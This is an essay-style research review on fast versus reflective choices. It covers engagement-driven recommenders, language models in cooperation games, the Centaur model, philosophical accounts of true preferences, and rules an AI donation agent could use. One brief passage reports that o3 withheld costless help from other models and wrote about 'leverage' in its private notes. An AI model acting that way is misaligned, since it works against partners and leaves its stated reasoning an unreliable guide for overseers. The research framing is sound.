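Two of these visits last for nine items, but one is worth nine times as much to the user as the other. A platform that measures only length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, visits become longer and less valuable until the user abruptly quits. This happens even if the platform wants to help its users and makes no money from their time. But if moreish items are also more enjoyable, some increase in p can benefit the user.

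Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use how often people come back to separate impulse from real benefit. They assume that each visit raises the chance of another through both impulse, whose effect fades quickly, and real benefit, whose effect fades slowly. In their simulations, 2% of the impulsive effect remains after one unit of time, compared with 37% of the beneficial one. They prove that the timing of visits is enough to recover both effects if they fade at different rates. The estimates get worse as the rates get closer, and the method fails when the rates are equal.

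The proof also assumes that what the platform shows does not depend on when the user previously visited. Many real platforms probably violate this assumption, since they adjust to each visit. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on data they generated from their own model. More fundamentally, the method separates effects by how quickly they fade, but addiction can also bring people back for years. The researchers say they do not model long-term addiction.

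Ratings are another possible source of evidence about a person's goals. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) assume that both choices and ratings reflect a mix of an item's lasting value, which they call enrichment, and its immediate appeal, or temptation. They also assume that ratings put more weight on enrichment, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose enrichment has a weight of one quarter in the choice score and three quarters in the rating score, and temptation has the remaining weight in each. An item with a choice score of 8 and a rating score of 4 must then have an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 10. If the weights were reversed because people reflected more when choosing, the same scores would mean an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 2. The estimate of the user's real interest therefore depends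 on the assumption that ratings are more reflective than choices.

Recommending the most enriching item often fails because people don't choose it. One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. Their system therefore accounts for what else the user might do. It may suggest a fairly tempting science programme to someone who would otherwise gamble, and something dull to a student who should be studying.

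It did better than systems based only on clicks or only on ratings, in simulations and in a test built from a large set of film ratings. That test also used simulated choices and relied on the assumption that temptation had no effect on the ratings, so it can't show whether ratings are really more reflective. For evidence from real users, Anwar and colleagues cite a Twitter study by Milli and co-workers, in which people were more satisfied with political posts selected by their stated preferences than with posts selected to keep them engaged.

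In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) add a second module to a recommender system. The module earns points when users avoid content and loses points when they stay too long. In simulations of users with habitual and goal-directed systems, this produced less addiction-like behaviour than a system built only to maximise engagement. In one version many users eventually left the platform, but training the two modules together led to steadier, moderate use. The researchers decided in advance which states counted as healthy, so the system did not have to learn what was good for its users.

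A developer could use these methods to study giving, for example by checking whether people who donate on impulse donate again, or by asking them a week later whether they are glad they gave. Those later answers need more caution than film ratings, because people are more likely to be embarrassed to say they regret helping a stranger than to say they disliked a film. They might say they are glad they gave even if they would keep the money next time.

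## How language models cooperate with and without reasoning

Language models learn from human writing and usually from human ratings. If people give on impulse and hold back on reflection, the models might have learned to do the same. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-4o play a one-shot public goods game based on the one in the 2012 paper.

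The model had 100 points and could contribute all or none of them. After the rules, the prompt stated that everything else, including "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction", was uncertain.

When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Li and Shirado then had it write out a set number of reasoning steps before answering, a technique called chain of thought. With five or six steps, contributions fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps the model contributed in 33% of trials. In another test, the model answered and then received the instruction "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This cut contributions by about 58%.

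Neither technique is neutral. In one trial, the last of five reasoning steps was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the prompt had not set self-interest as the goal. Telling a model to answer again may also suggest that its first answer was wrong, much as telling people to follow their emotions may suggest that they should be nice.

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. Each model played each game 100 times. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the model without reasoning, followed by the figure for the model with it.

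| Models | Contributed, public goods game | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Share given, dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o and o1 | 96, 20 | 95, 16 | 50%, 42% |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100, 2 | 96, 3 | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23, 0 | 3, 0 | 49%, 28% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99, 93 | 100, 96 | 41%, 32% |

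The model with reasoning was less generous in every comparison, but the size of the difference varied widely. The Claude comparison is the cleanest because extended thinking is a setting on a single model. In the public goods game, that setting made a difference of only six trials in 100. The other rows compare models that their developers trained differently, so the gaps may come from the training rather than the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a model can be selfish without reasoning first.

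Reasoning did not always move the models towards self-interest. In the ultimatum game, a selfish responder should accept almost any offer, but R1's minimum acceptable offer averaged 22% of the money, compared with 10% for V3.

Li and Shirado then had groups of four models play ten rounds without telling them the number of rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more o1 players earned less. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o initially contributed 95% of the time and o1 20%, and the group's overall contribution rate ended below 50%.

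### Newer models and repeated games

Another early experiment seemed to confirm the pattern. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, the players could choose to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 tokens and GPT-4o 13.7, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. People in the experiment that inspired the design had contributed 18.3.

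However, in the same study, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more when it was set to reason more. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The increase may not be reliable, because the average at the high setting comes from a single run, in which about 66% of contributions were 15 tokens or more and about 30% were five or fewer. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning in itself makes models selfish.

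Later comparisons found no consistent effect of reasoning on cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them repeated for ten rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than V3 (36.6% against 31.0%), the reverse of what Li and Shirado found.

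Differences between developers and between generations of models were far larger. Among the 16 models that all played one another, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 71.5%, but it played only against scripted partners, so its figure isn't strictly comparable.

In the most recent comparison, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026), de Melo, Feng and colleagues had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with scripted partners. Cooperation was not generally lower among newer reasoning models than among older models without reasoning. Of the older models, Claude 3.5 cooperated 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o 42.9%. Of the newer ones, Claude 4.6 Sonnet cooperated 56.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 54.4% and Gemini 3 52.3%.

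The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. In the last round with a generous partner, when the partner could no longer retaliate, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and the facial expressions it was shown.

De Melo and colleagues caution that the two sets of models differ in much more than reasoning, including their training data and safety training. The researchers also tested the models differently, by asking the newer ones to explain every decision and the older ones to do so only in separate runs, because explaining a choice can change it.

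These results are compatible with the one-shot findings, because a selfish player has a reason to cooperate in a repeated game. Reasoning may make models better at earning points, which would lower cooperation when the game is played once but not when a partner can reciprocate. De Melo and colleagues found some support for this in a "harmony game", where cooperating always earns a player more. The reasoning models cooperated every time, while the older models did so only about 60% of the time. The older models' cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma therefore isn't enough to show that they deliberately gave up points to benefit someone else.

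But better calculation can't be the whole explanation. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without written reasoning in games of up to 500 rounds. With the last 80 rounds in its prompt, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated fully in three of the four games even when it reasoned. In the fourth, it cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning often lists a partner's past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

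They also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to the long-run benefits of cooperating. Its cooperation in the public goods game rose from 50% to almost 100% with 80 rounds in the prompt, and it also rose in three games not in the training examples. Since 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, the model may partly have learned to cooperate, not just to look ahead. Even so, the experiment suggests the kind of reasoning matters more than the amount.

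### Why this is weak evidence about people

In the 21-laboratory replication, hurried and delayed players' contributions differed by less than half a percentage point. GPT-4o and o1 differed by 76 points. The models' behaviour is closer to the claim in the 2012 paper than to what people do on average under time limits. That paper was probably in their training data, along with the many textbooks that call contributing nothing the rational choice in a one-shot game. Li and Shirado withheld the number of rounds in the repeated game partly because the models may have learned from the research on such games. The same problem applies to the one-shot game, which is at least as well known.

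A model that answers directly also differs from a hurried person. The deadline keeps the person from deliberating, and contributing means giving up real money. The model has no deadline and can't spend its points, so its choice resembles a stated judgment as much as a fast choice. GPT-4o took two seconds to answer and o1 took 26, mostly because o1 generated more text. De Melo and colleagues use "System 1" and "System 2" only as metaphors for the two kinds of model.

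A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its choice. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative? (2026)*, models could help one another without giving anything up, yet some withheld help. OpenAI's o3 wrote about "leverage" and bargaining in its private notes. This looks like a motive, but the paper acknowledges that such text may rationalise a choice rather than determine it.

Small changes to a prompt can matter more than the structure of the game. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six copies of a model choose how much to contribute to a shared pool. If the pool missed its target, a catastrophe might wipe out everyone's savings. Four of the five models tested contributed even when the chance of a catastrophe was zero and contributing could only lose them money. Neutral wording didn't change this, but most models gave less at zero risk when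 told that only their own payoff mattered. Several could identify the more profitable strategy when asked separately, but still contributed about the same amount.

Further training after a model has learned to predict text also has a large effect on cooperation. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared Qwen 2.5 models before and after training to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions contributed more in the first round of a public goods game. People's contributions usually fall over repeated rounds, but the models' stayed flat or rose.

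Li and Shirado suggest that models learn to give from human feedback, while reasoning techniques carry over a competitive outlook from games such as poker. The claim about feedback is plausible and fits Teo's result, but the claim about reasoning is speculative. A simpler possibility is that reasoning models learn to treat the game as a textbook exercise because they practice on problems with checkable answers.

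Developers who train a model on generous choices may not get a generous model. GPT-4o answered the same question differently when it had to write out its reasoning, so a model could learn one pattern from people's choices and follow another when it reasons at length.

### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

The models described so far learned about people mostly from text. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, Centaur, directly on people's choices in experiments. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and each participant's responses. The resulting data set, Psych-101, has about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on it to create Centaur.

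Given the transcript up to the point where a person chooses, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible response. It is trained with the same −log penalty as reward models, applied only to the human responses, so it learns to predict people's behaviour rather than the wording of the instructions.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had left out of its training. Its average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. A penalty of 0.44 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and 0.58 to about 56%. Centaur also predicted choices well in some experiments unlike those in its training data, including economic games and moral decisions.

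Centaur was trained on people's choices and not their response times, but its uncertainty about a choice predicted well how long people took to make it. This fits the idea that people slow down when their options are nearly tied. In another test, Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's moves with only 35%. The human participants in the original study were also less accurate at predicting the artificial player.

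Critics dispute how much this reveals about the mind. *Not Even Wrong (2025)* argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind (2025)* found that Centaur predicted a person's next choice well but did not behave like a person when it generated a whole series of choices itself. In a card-sorting task outside its training data, it predicted people less well than a specialised model, and when it played the task itself, it kept following outdated rules more often than people do. Good predictions in familiar experiments therefore do not guarantee that Centaur would respond like a person to a new kind of time pressure.

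Predicting players' choices, even perfectly, would not give a model values. Suppose 60% of players contribute. With no other information, the best prediction is that a new player has a 60% chance of contributing. A reward model fitted to the same choices gives "contribute" the higher score, and a system trained only to maximise that score would contribute every time. Contributing becomes that system's goal only because the developer decided to use the choices this way.

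Centaur also has to predict mistakes. If hurried players often misread the rules, its predictions will be more accurate if they account for this. An assistant could use those predictions to warn a player about the rules, but it would do harm if it treated her mistaken choice as what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even a flawless version of Centaur would need further assumptions to tell her goals from her errors.

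## Arguments over which response expresses a person's values

Learning a person's values from her choices requires an assumption about which choices reveal them. AI researchers seldom state theirs. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute. The invented player from the first section gives when she has ten seconds and keeps her money when she has to wait. Substituting preferences for values doesn't help in her case, because she seems to have two preferences.

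People like her may be uncommon, since few answers in the two-response experiment by Bago and colleagues changed from contributing to keeping. But her case is a useful test for theories of what people value, especially if she understood the rules both times.

### Correcting the first response

John Rawls, an American political philosopher, thought moral theory should start from "considered judgments". *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951) sets conditions for these. The person judging must have looked into the facts, feel sure of the verdict, and not stand to gain from it. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, preferably of a familiar kind, and other competent judges must tend to agree about similar cases.

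A player who thinks for a minute has more time to consider the facts, which counts in favour of her slow choice. But she gains by keeping the money, so self-interest may have biased that choice. Her fast gift is less open to that suspicion, but she made it without any inquiry. Neither response meets Rawls's conditions. Someone who watched the game and earned nothing from it would be better placed to say what she ought to do.

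Rawls also wanted considered judgments to be "intuitive", meaning that they do not come from consciously applying an ethical principle, because he wanted to use them to test principles. Such a judgment can still follow long reflection. A player who spent her minute applying the rule "produce the largest total" would not meet this condition, even if she then gave everything.

In Rawls's later work, considered judgments are only a starting point. People then revise their judgments and principles until the two agree, a method called reflective equilibrium. Rawls proposed leaving out judgments that people make with hesitation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives a counterexample. Someone with far-right views may feel faintly drawn to equality, and a rule that discards hesitant judgments would remove the one thing that might have changed his mind. The player's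 brief warmth towards strangers could be a judgment of this kind.

Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. According to *Why being "rational" may not be so hot*, a critical reply to Brandt, he also ruled out desires that come from faulty conditioning, such as a response generalized too widely. The social heuristics hypothesis explains the fast gift in much the same way, as a habit from lasting relationships that carries over to strangers, so Brandt's test seems to favour keeping the money.

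That may be too quick. People acquire most of their likes by association, and critics have objected that the test would condemn a fondness for Christmas carols or even affection for one's mother. The test would also require the player to keep all the relevant facts in mind, including what her money would do for the others. Whether this moves her probably depends on how much she already cared about other people. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects in a similar way to Brandt's larger argument that rational people would choose a utilitarian society. It argues that they would choose it mainly because they are already benevolent, not because of the psychotherapy.

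The economist John Harsanyi distinguished actual preferences, which people show in what they do and say, from the informed preferences they would have if they knew everything relevant. His *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) also distinguishes unreasoned preferences, which people acquire through learning, from reasoned ones. In Bear and Rand's model, a player who deliberates learns that the game is one-shot, so her slow choice is better informed. In most real experiments, the instructions already make this clear, so a player who has read them may learn nothing new by waiting.

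Harsanyi also distinguished personal preferences, which may favour a person's own interests, from moral preferences, which people form by trying to give everyone's interests equal weight. With equal weights, only the group's total matters, so the player's moral preference is to contribute everything, though her informed personal preference may still be to keep it all. More reflection won't turn one into the other, so a developer who wants "the reflective answer" has to decide which preference to ask for.

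In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. If the player wishes she were more generous, her extrapolated self might give, even though an extra minute to think led her to keep the money. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find it far from clear how to put such ideas into practice. Nobody can carry out the extrapolation, and making people wait ten seconds is a very poor substitute.

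### Reasons to trust the first response

The philosopher Peter Railton defends intuition as a product of learning. In his view, feelings belong to a flexible system that keeps adjusting to experience, so a quick response can draw on far more evidence than a person could list in a minute, and may even be reliable in new situations. The player's urge to give might reflect years of seeing what happens to groups in which people hold back. *Against Reflective Equilibrium?*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, accepts that feelings are part of a sophisticated learning system but doubts that they play much part in moral judgment. If they don't, Railton's argument may not cover moral intuitions.

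If Railton is right about a particular person, her quick choices should respond to what is at stake. The evidence is mixed. Quick players responded to the payoffs in the experiment by Krajbich and colleagues, but barely did in those by Recalde and colleagues.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgments usually come from intuition, and that people then reason mostly to justify them to others. The people in an earlier section who defended AI answers they had rejected behaved much as he would expect. The player, however, abandoned her first response instead of defending it.

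Haidt accepts that private reflection sometimes changes a judgment, for instance by bringing up a new intuition. Perhaps the wait gave her fear of being exploited time to surface, and she thought "the others will probably keep theirs" afterwards, as a reason. Her slow choice would then be a second intuition, and neither choice would have special authority as an expression of her values.

Reflection may also serve self-interest. A player who wants to keep the money without feeling selfish has a motive to look for a belief that makes keeping it acceptable, and to stop looking once she finds one. On this view, she has the same values whether she decides quickly or slowly, and extra time only gives her more chances to find an excuse for not acting on them.

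The suspicion that people use extra time to find excuses is easy to take too far. Someone who thinks for longer may remember that she needs the money for rent, and a reason isn't bad just because it is convenient. A fairer test would be whether she accepts the same reason from other people. If she would call another player selfish for keeping the money for that reason, her own reason was probably an excuse.

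### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Joshua Greene, a co-author of the 2012 paper on spontaneous giving, recommends intuition for familiar problems and deliberation for unfamiliar ones, where people have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience". *Against Reflective Equilibrium?* uses a version of this argument against Rawls. If people's considered judgments come from fast processes, which give up accuracy for speed, then principles that fit those judgments will contain the same errors. The notes compare this to Aristotelian physics, which works well enough in everyday life but gives wrong answers elsewhere. They add that nobody can yet say much about which situations are unfamiliar.

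The public goods game shows why that is a problem. People have always faced situations like it, in which each person gains by holding back but everyone is better off if all contribute. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), Greene advises trusting gut feelings in conflicts between "me" and "us", which would mean the player should give, and saving deliberation for conflicts between groups with different moral outlooks.

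But a single anonymous game with strangers is also unusual, both in human evolution and in most people's lives. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, this is why her habit costs her money. On this description she should stop and think, and may end up keeping her $4. Both descriptions of the game are accurate, so no one can apply Greene's rule without first deciding which features of a situation make it familiar.

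### A misapplied habit or a decent disposition

If the social heuristics hypothesis is entirely true of the player, her gift came from a habit she learned because it benefited her. Two observers could accept that explanation and still disagree about whether the gift expresses her values.

One view is that the player's quick choice to cooperate was a mistake. A British tourist in New York who looks the wrong way before crossing the road is following a habit that keeps him safe at home. Nobody thinks this shows what he values, and he would thank anyone who pulled him back. Similarly, the player's habit of cooperating normally serves her interests, but this time it didn't.

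The other observer thinks the gift was decent. Someone who tips a waiter in a city she will never revisit may have learned to tip where the waiters knew her, but few people would call the tip a mistake. Similarly, an adult whose parents taught her to share by praising her isn't confused if she still shares when nobody will praise her. On this view, a decent person doesn't check whether helping will benefit her, and the player departed from her values when she began to check.

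The observers disagree about whether a habit that formed because it benefited a person must always be judged by whether it benefits them. Experiments on response times cannot settle this, and Peysakhovich's dual-system model assumes an answer. Knowing where the habit came from is not enough either. Rawls argued in 1951 that whether moral judgments are objective does not depend on their causes, such as emotion or upbringing.

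More psychological evidence could narrow the disagreement. A player who gives only when it helps the others looks less like the tourist. But she may care about both the others and her own money, and the observers would still have to argue about which concern should prevail.

Some players in the experiment by Bago and colleagues switched from keeping to contributing, the reverse of the invented player's switch. An observer who trusts reflection should say that those players are generous at heart and that the invented player is not. An observer who trusts first responses should say the opposite. Anyone who treats the gift as the true response in both cases is relying on the belief that giving is good. That moral belief may well be correct, but no finding about fast and slow thinking supports it.

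### People's own trust in deliberation

Perhaps people's own opinion of the two kinds of thinking could help settle which response expresses their values. De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks*, had about 3,000 people in 11 studies rate imaginary reasoners. Some followed their intuition and spent little time or effort on a problem, while others reflected deeply. The reasoners also varied in how accurate their answers had been.

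People rated deliberative reasoners higher than intuitive ones, even when both had the same record. In one study, the descriptions included exact scores, such as 95% correct, and the preference remained. In another, people could win a £1 bonus by correctly betting on who would solve a new problem. About 77% bet on the accurate deliberator and 22% on the equally accurate intuitive reasoner.

The preference also held under time pressure. In the strictest study, people had 5.5 seconds to read a description and rate it while remembering a pattern of crosses. When the description did not mention accuracy, they rated deliberators 1.89 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. With unlimited time and nothing to remember, the same people rated deliberators 2.80 points higher.

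People favoured deliberation even when they had little chance to deliberate. This answers one objection to trusting deliberation, that people's endorsement of it is circular because they favour it only after deliberating. They seem to favour slow thinking whether they are thinking quickly or slowly. That gives a developer some reason, by people's own standards, to allow them time on hard questions that have right answers, such as which choice in a game earns the most.

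This result gives much less support to the claim that the player's slow choice expresses her values. The studies were about solving difficult problems, and no one rated a person deciding whether to give. De Neys and Raoelison doubt that the result extends to subjective matters. If someone asks "Do you love me?", a quick answer may seem more authentic than one that follows a long pause. Similarly, a quick gift might seem more sincere.

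The preference for deliberation may itself be a habit that people carry too far. Deliberation usually deserves credit because it makes answers more accurate, but people gave it extra credit even when the accuracy was equal. They may have had a good reason, such as expecting a careful thinker to do better on harder problems later. Still, if an observer dismisses the player's gift as an overextended habit, the same objection may apply to the observer's own quick preference for deliberation.

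Language models seem to have picked up the same preference. When De Neys and Raoelison gave the descriptions to ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, both rated deliberators higher, and their average scores were close to people's. So if a developer asked such a model to choose between a person's fast and slow responses, it might pick the slow one only because of what people commonly write about thinking.

### Whether there is one true preference

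The player may have no single true preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a shell of ordinary psychology.

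One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked about selling it back. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at only $3.12. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

The player's choices differ slightly because time to think can give her a reason to change her mind, but an argument by Infante and colleagues covers this too. They imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit according to which is more prominent on a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there is no formula for weighing health against enjoyment. If reasoning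 doesn't settle the choice, he makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent.

A super-reasoning version of the player would know exactly what her gift costs her and how much the others gain from it, but she might still find that reasoning doesn't determine how much strangers should count. In that case, she could give one time and keep her money another without being wrong either time.

Infante and colleagues also reject the idea that System 2, or slow thinking, could be the inner rational agent. Slow thinking evolved later than fast thinking and may mainly help when fast thinking runs into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

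They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. People who pay more than they need to for identical electricity are presumably making a mistake by their own standards, and so is a player who contributes only because she misread the rules and expected to earn more. An observer can correct her error without claiming to know how much she cares about strangers.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the economists' approach by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together and doesn't require an inner agent. This may justify the approach in general, but it doesn't obviously show which response expresses the player's values, because she could make her attitudes fit together by always giving or by always keeping.

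Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation, for people who still need a model. A modeller can adjust inconsistent data to make them usable, as long as nobody claims to have discovered what the person really wanted. A reward model that gives "contribute" the same score whether or not the player was hurried would be a simplification of this kind.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that even careful corrections depend on value judgments from somewhere else. For example, someone has to decide what counts as full information. For the player, "nobody will ever find out" could be a fact she needs to know or a temptation she should ignore.

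Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that informed preferences are a reasonable target when a person lacked facts or hadn't thought hard enough. But people also change through drift, deliberate effort, or adapting to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and their later preferences are then no better informed than their earlier ones. If the player became less generous after dozens of one-shot games, she might have learned something about the games, or playing them might have weakened her concern for others.

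They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their roles. RLHF already works partly like this, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether it is what they personally want. In their view, a good general-purpose assistant would admit that it is unsure of a person's values, recognise that some choices are hard, and help the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better. It could explain the game to the player and leave the decision to her, without first working out whether her gift or her second thoughts expressed her values.

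That avoids the problem only while she is there to decide. An AI agent managing her donations while she sleeps has to either give or not give, and its role may not determine which. People also have to agree on what each role requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate these standards, but those people may also answer differently after ten seconds than after a week.

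## Settling conflicts between fast choices and slow judgments

An AI agent that manages donations needs a rule for turning a person's conflicting fast and slow answers into a decision, even if philosophers haven't agreed on which answer expresses the person's values. Its developer could use only the fast answers or only the slow ones, average the two, keep only data from people whose two answers agree, show people both answers and let them decide, or choose which answer to use based on the situation. The developer could also record the disagreement as uncertainty and have the AI ask the person or refrain from acting.

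An invented data set shows how these rules differ. One hundred people play a public goods game with $4 each, and for simplicity they can only give all of it or keep all of it. Each person answers within a few seconds and then again after a wait. Sixty give both times, 15 switch from giving to keeping, 10 switch from keeping to giving, and 15 keep both times.

| Rule | Share counted as giving | Treatment of the 25 who switched |
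|---|---|---|
| Fast answers only | 75% | 15 count as givers, 10 as keepers |
| Slow answers only | 70% | 10 count as givers, 15 as keepers |
| Average | 72.5% | Each counts as half a giver |
| Only people whose answers agree | 80% of 75 people | Left out |
| Each person decides after seeing both | 60% to 85% | Depends on what they decide |
| The situation decides | 60% to 85% | Depends on how each answer came about |
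| Keep the disagreement | 60% to 85% | The AI asks them or holds back |

Giving comes out ahead of keeping under every rule, so a system that had to make the same decision for everyone would give whichever rule it used. The choice of rule matters when the AI acts for people one at a time. Using only fast answers and using only slow answers lead to opposite decisions for all 25 switchers, although the totals differ by only five points. Averaging has the same problem, but it is harder to see. Changing the weights can only move the total between 70% and 75%, but whichever kind of answer gets more than half the weight determines whether each of the 25 counts mainly as giving or as keeping.

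Keeping only the people whose fast and slow answers match produces the largest lead for giving. A Bradley-Terry model would put giving 1.39 points ahead, compared with 1.10 for the fast answers and 0.85 for the slow ones. But the developer gets this larger lead by discarding a quarter of the people, much as excluding late players can create an apparent effect of time pressure. Matching answers also aren't necessarily right, because someone may misread the rules both times.

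The gap between 75% and 70% could also be chance. If each of the 25 switchers had tossed a coin to decide which way to switch, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 10 would come up about 42% of the time. The developer therefore has little evidence that thinking makes people less generous on average. There is good evidence that many of them don't answer the same way twice, but with only two answers from each person, the developer can't tell whether the extra time changed their minds or they would have switched anyway.

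### Setting aside mistakes

A rule based on the situation, such as "trust intuition in familiar situations", would select the same kind of answer for everyone in the example, because they all played the same game. To treat the switchers differently, the developer has to look at how each person reached their answer.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) start from the cautious principle that a person unambiguously chooses giving over keeping if she never keeps the money when she could give it. By this standard, 60 people in the example choose giving, 15 choose keeping, and the other 25 have no ranking. Researchers can then refine the result by setting aside choices when they have evidence that these were mistakes, for instance because the person misunderstood what was on offer.

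Suppose that six of the 15 people who switched from giving to keeping had misread the rules when hurried but understood them after the wait. If we set aside their fast answers, they count as keepers. That leaves 60 givers, 21 keepers and 19 people without a ranking, so between 60% and 79% want to give.

The remaining 19 are difficult to handle because they understood the game both times and made no identifiable error. A short deadline doesn't show that a person made a mistake. One researcher might set aside all the hurried answers because people had no time to think, and another might set aside all the slow ones because people had time to find excuses. Choosing between these approaches is a value judgment, as Edelman and colleagues would expect.

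The word "never" also causes a problem, because the more often the developer asks someone, the more likely she is to end up without a ranking, even if her leaning is clear. Someone who gives 90% of the time, whatever the time limit, has an 81% chance of giving on both of two occasions, but only a 35% chance of giving on all of ten. The developer could replace "never" with "rarely", but would then have to choose a threshold.

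### Asking or holding back

An AI agent could ask the people without a ranking. This is worthwhile if the interruption bothers them less than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose a wrong decision is as bad for a person as losing $2, which is what a player loses by contributing $4 in this game. If the AI thinks she is equally likely to want either option, deciding for her costs her $1 on average, so it should ask unless the interruption would bother her more than losing a dollar. If she gave both times, the AI might be 95% sure what she wants. Deciding for her would then cost her only 10 cents on average, so it should probably go ahead without asking.

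Holding back is a sensible default when a decision is hard to reverse. If the AI doesn't make a donation today, the user can usually make it tomorrow, but she may be unable to get back one it has made. But in a one-shot game, holding back means keeping the money, so a developer who chose this default would in effect have sided with keeping for all 25 switchers.

### Showing people their own contradictions

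Asking people to settle a conflict between a fast choice and a slow judgment helps only if they can settle it and aren't just trying to look consistent. Economists have studied both conditions using choices between lotteries.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical retirement investments. The students faced some choices in more than one form. For example, they might see an investment as two 50-50 draws in a row, and later see it with the combined probabilities already worked out. When a student's choices conflicted, the program showed them side by side and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Students could change either choice, swap both or leave them alone. The program also showed them some pairs of choices that already matched.

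The 237 students who attended a second session two to four weeks later made 46.0% of their conflicting pairs consistent but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already matched. When they revised a choice, their most common explanation was "I made a mistake when I first chose" (46%), but in 38% of cases they reported that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. That second explanation is a problem for a developer who hopes to uncover a preference that existed before the questions. When students left a conflict alone, they usually said the two situations were different enough to justify different choices.

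The low figure for matching pairs shows that people don't change their answers just because they're offered the chance. It doesn't rule out pressure to look consistent, because choices that already match create no such pressure. Benjamin and colleagues have better evidence on this point. Students who revised only to look consistent could have settled on one choice in the first session and the opposite choice in the second. But their choices matched across the two sessions 72.2% of the time after revision, compared with 68.1% before. Pressure to look consistent within a session doesn't easily explain this small increase.

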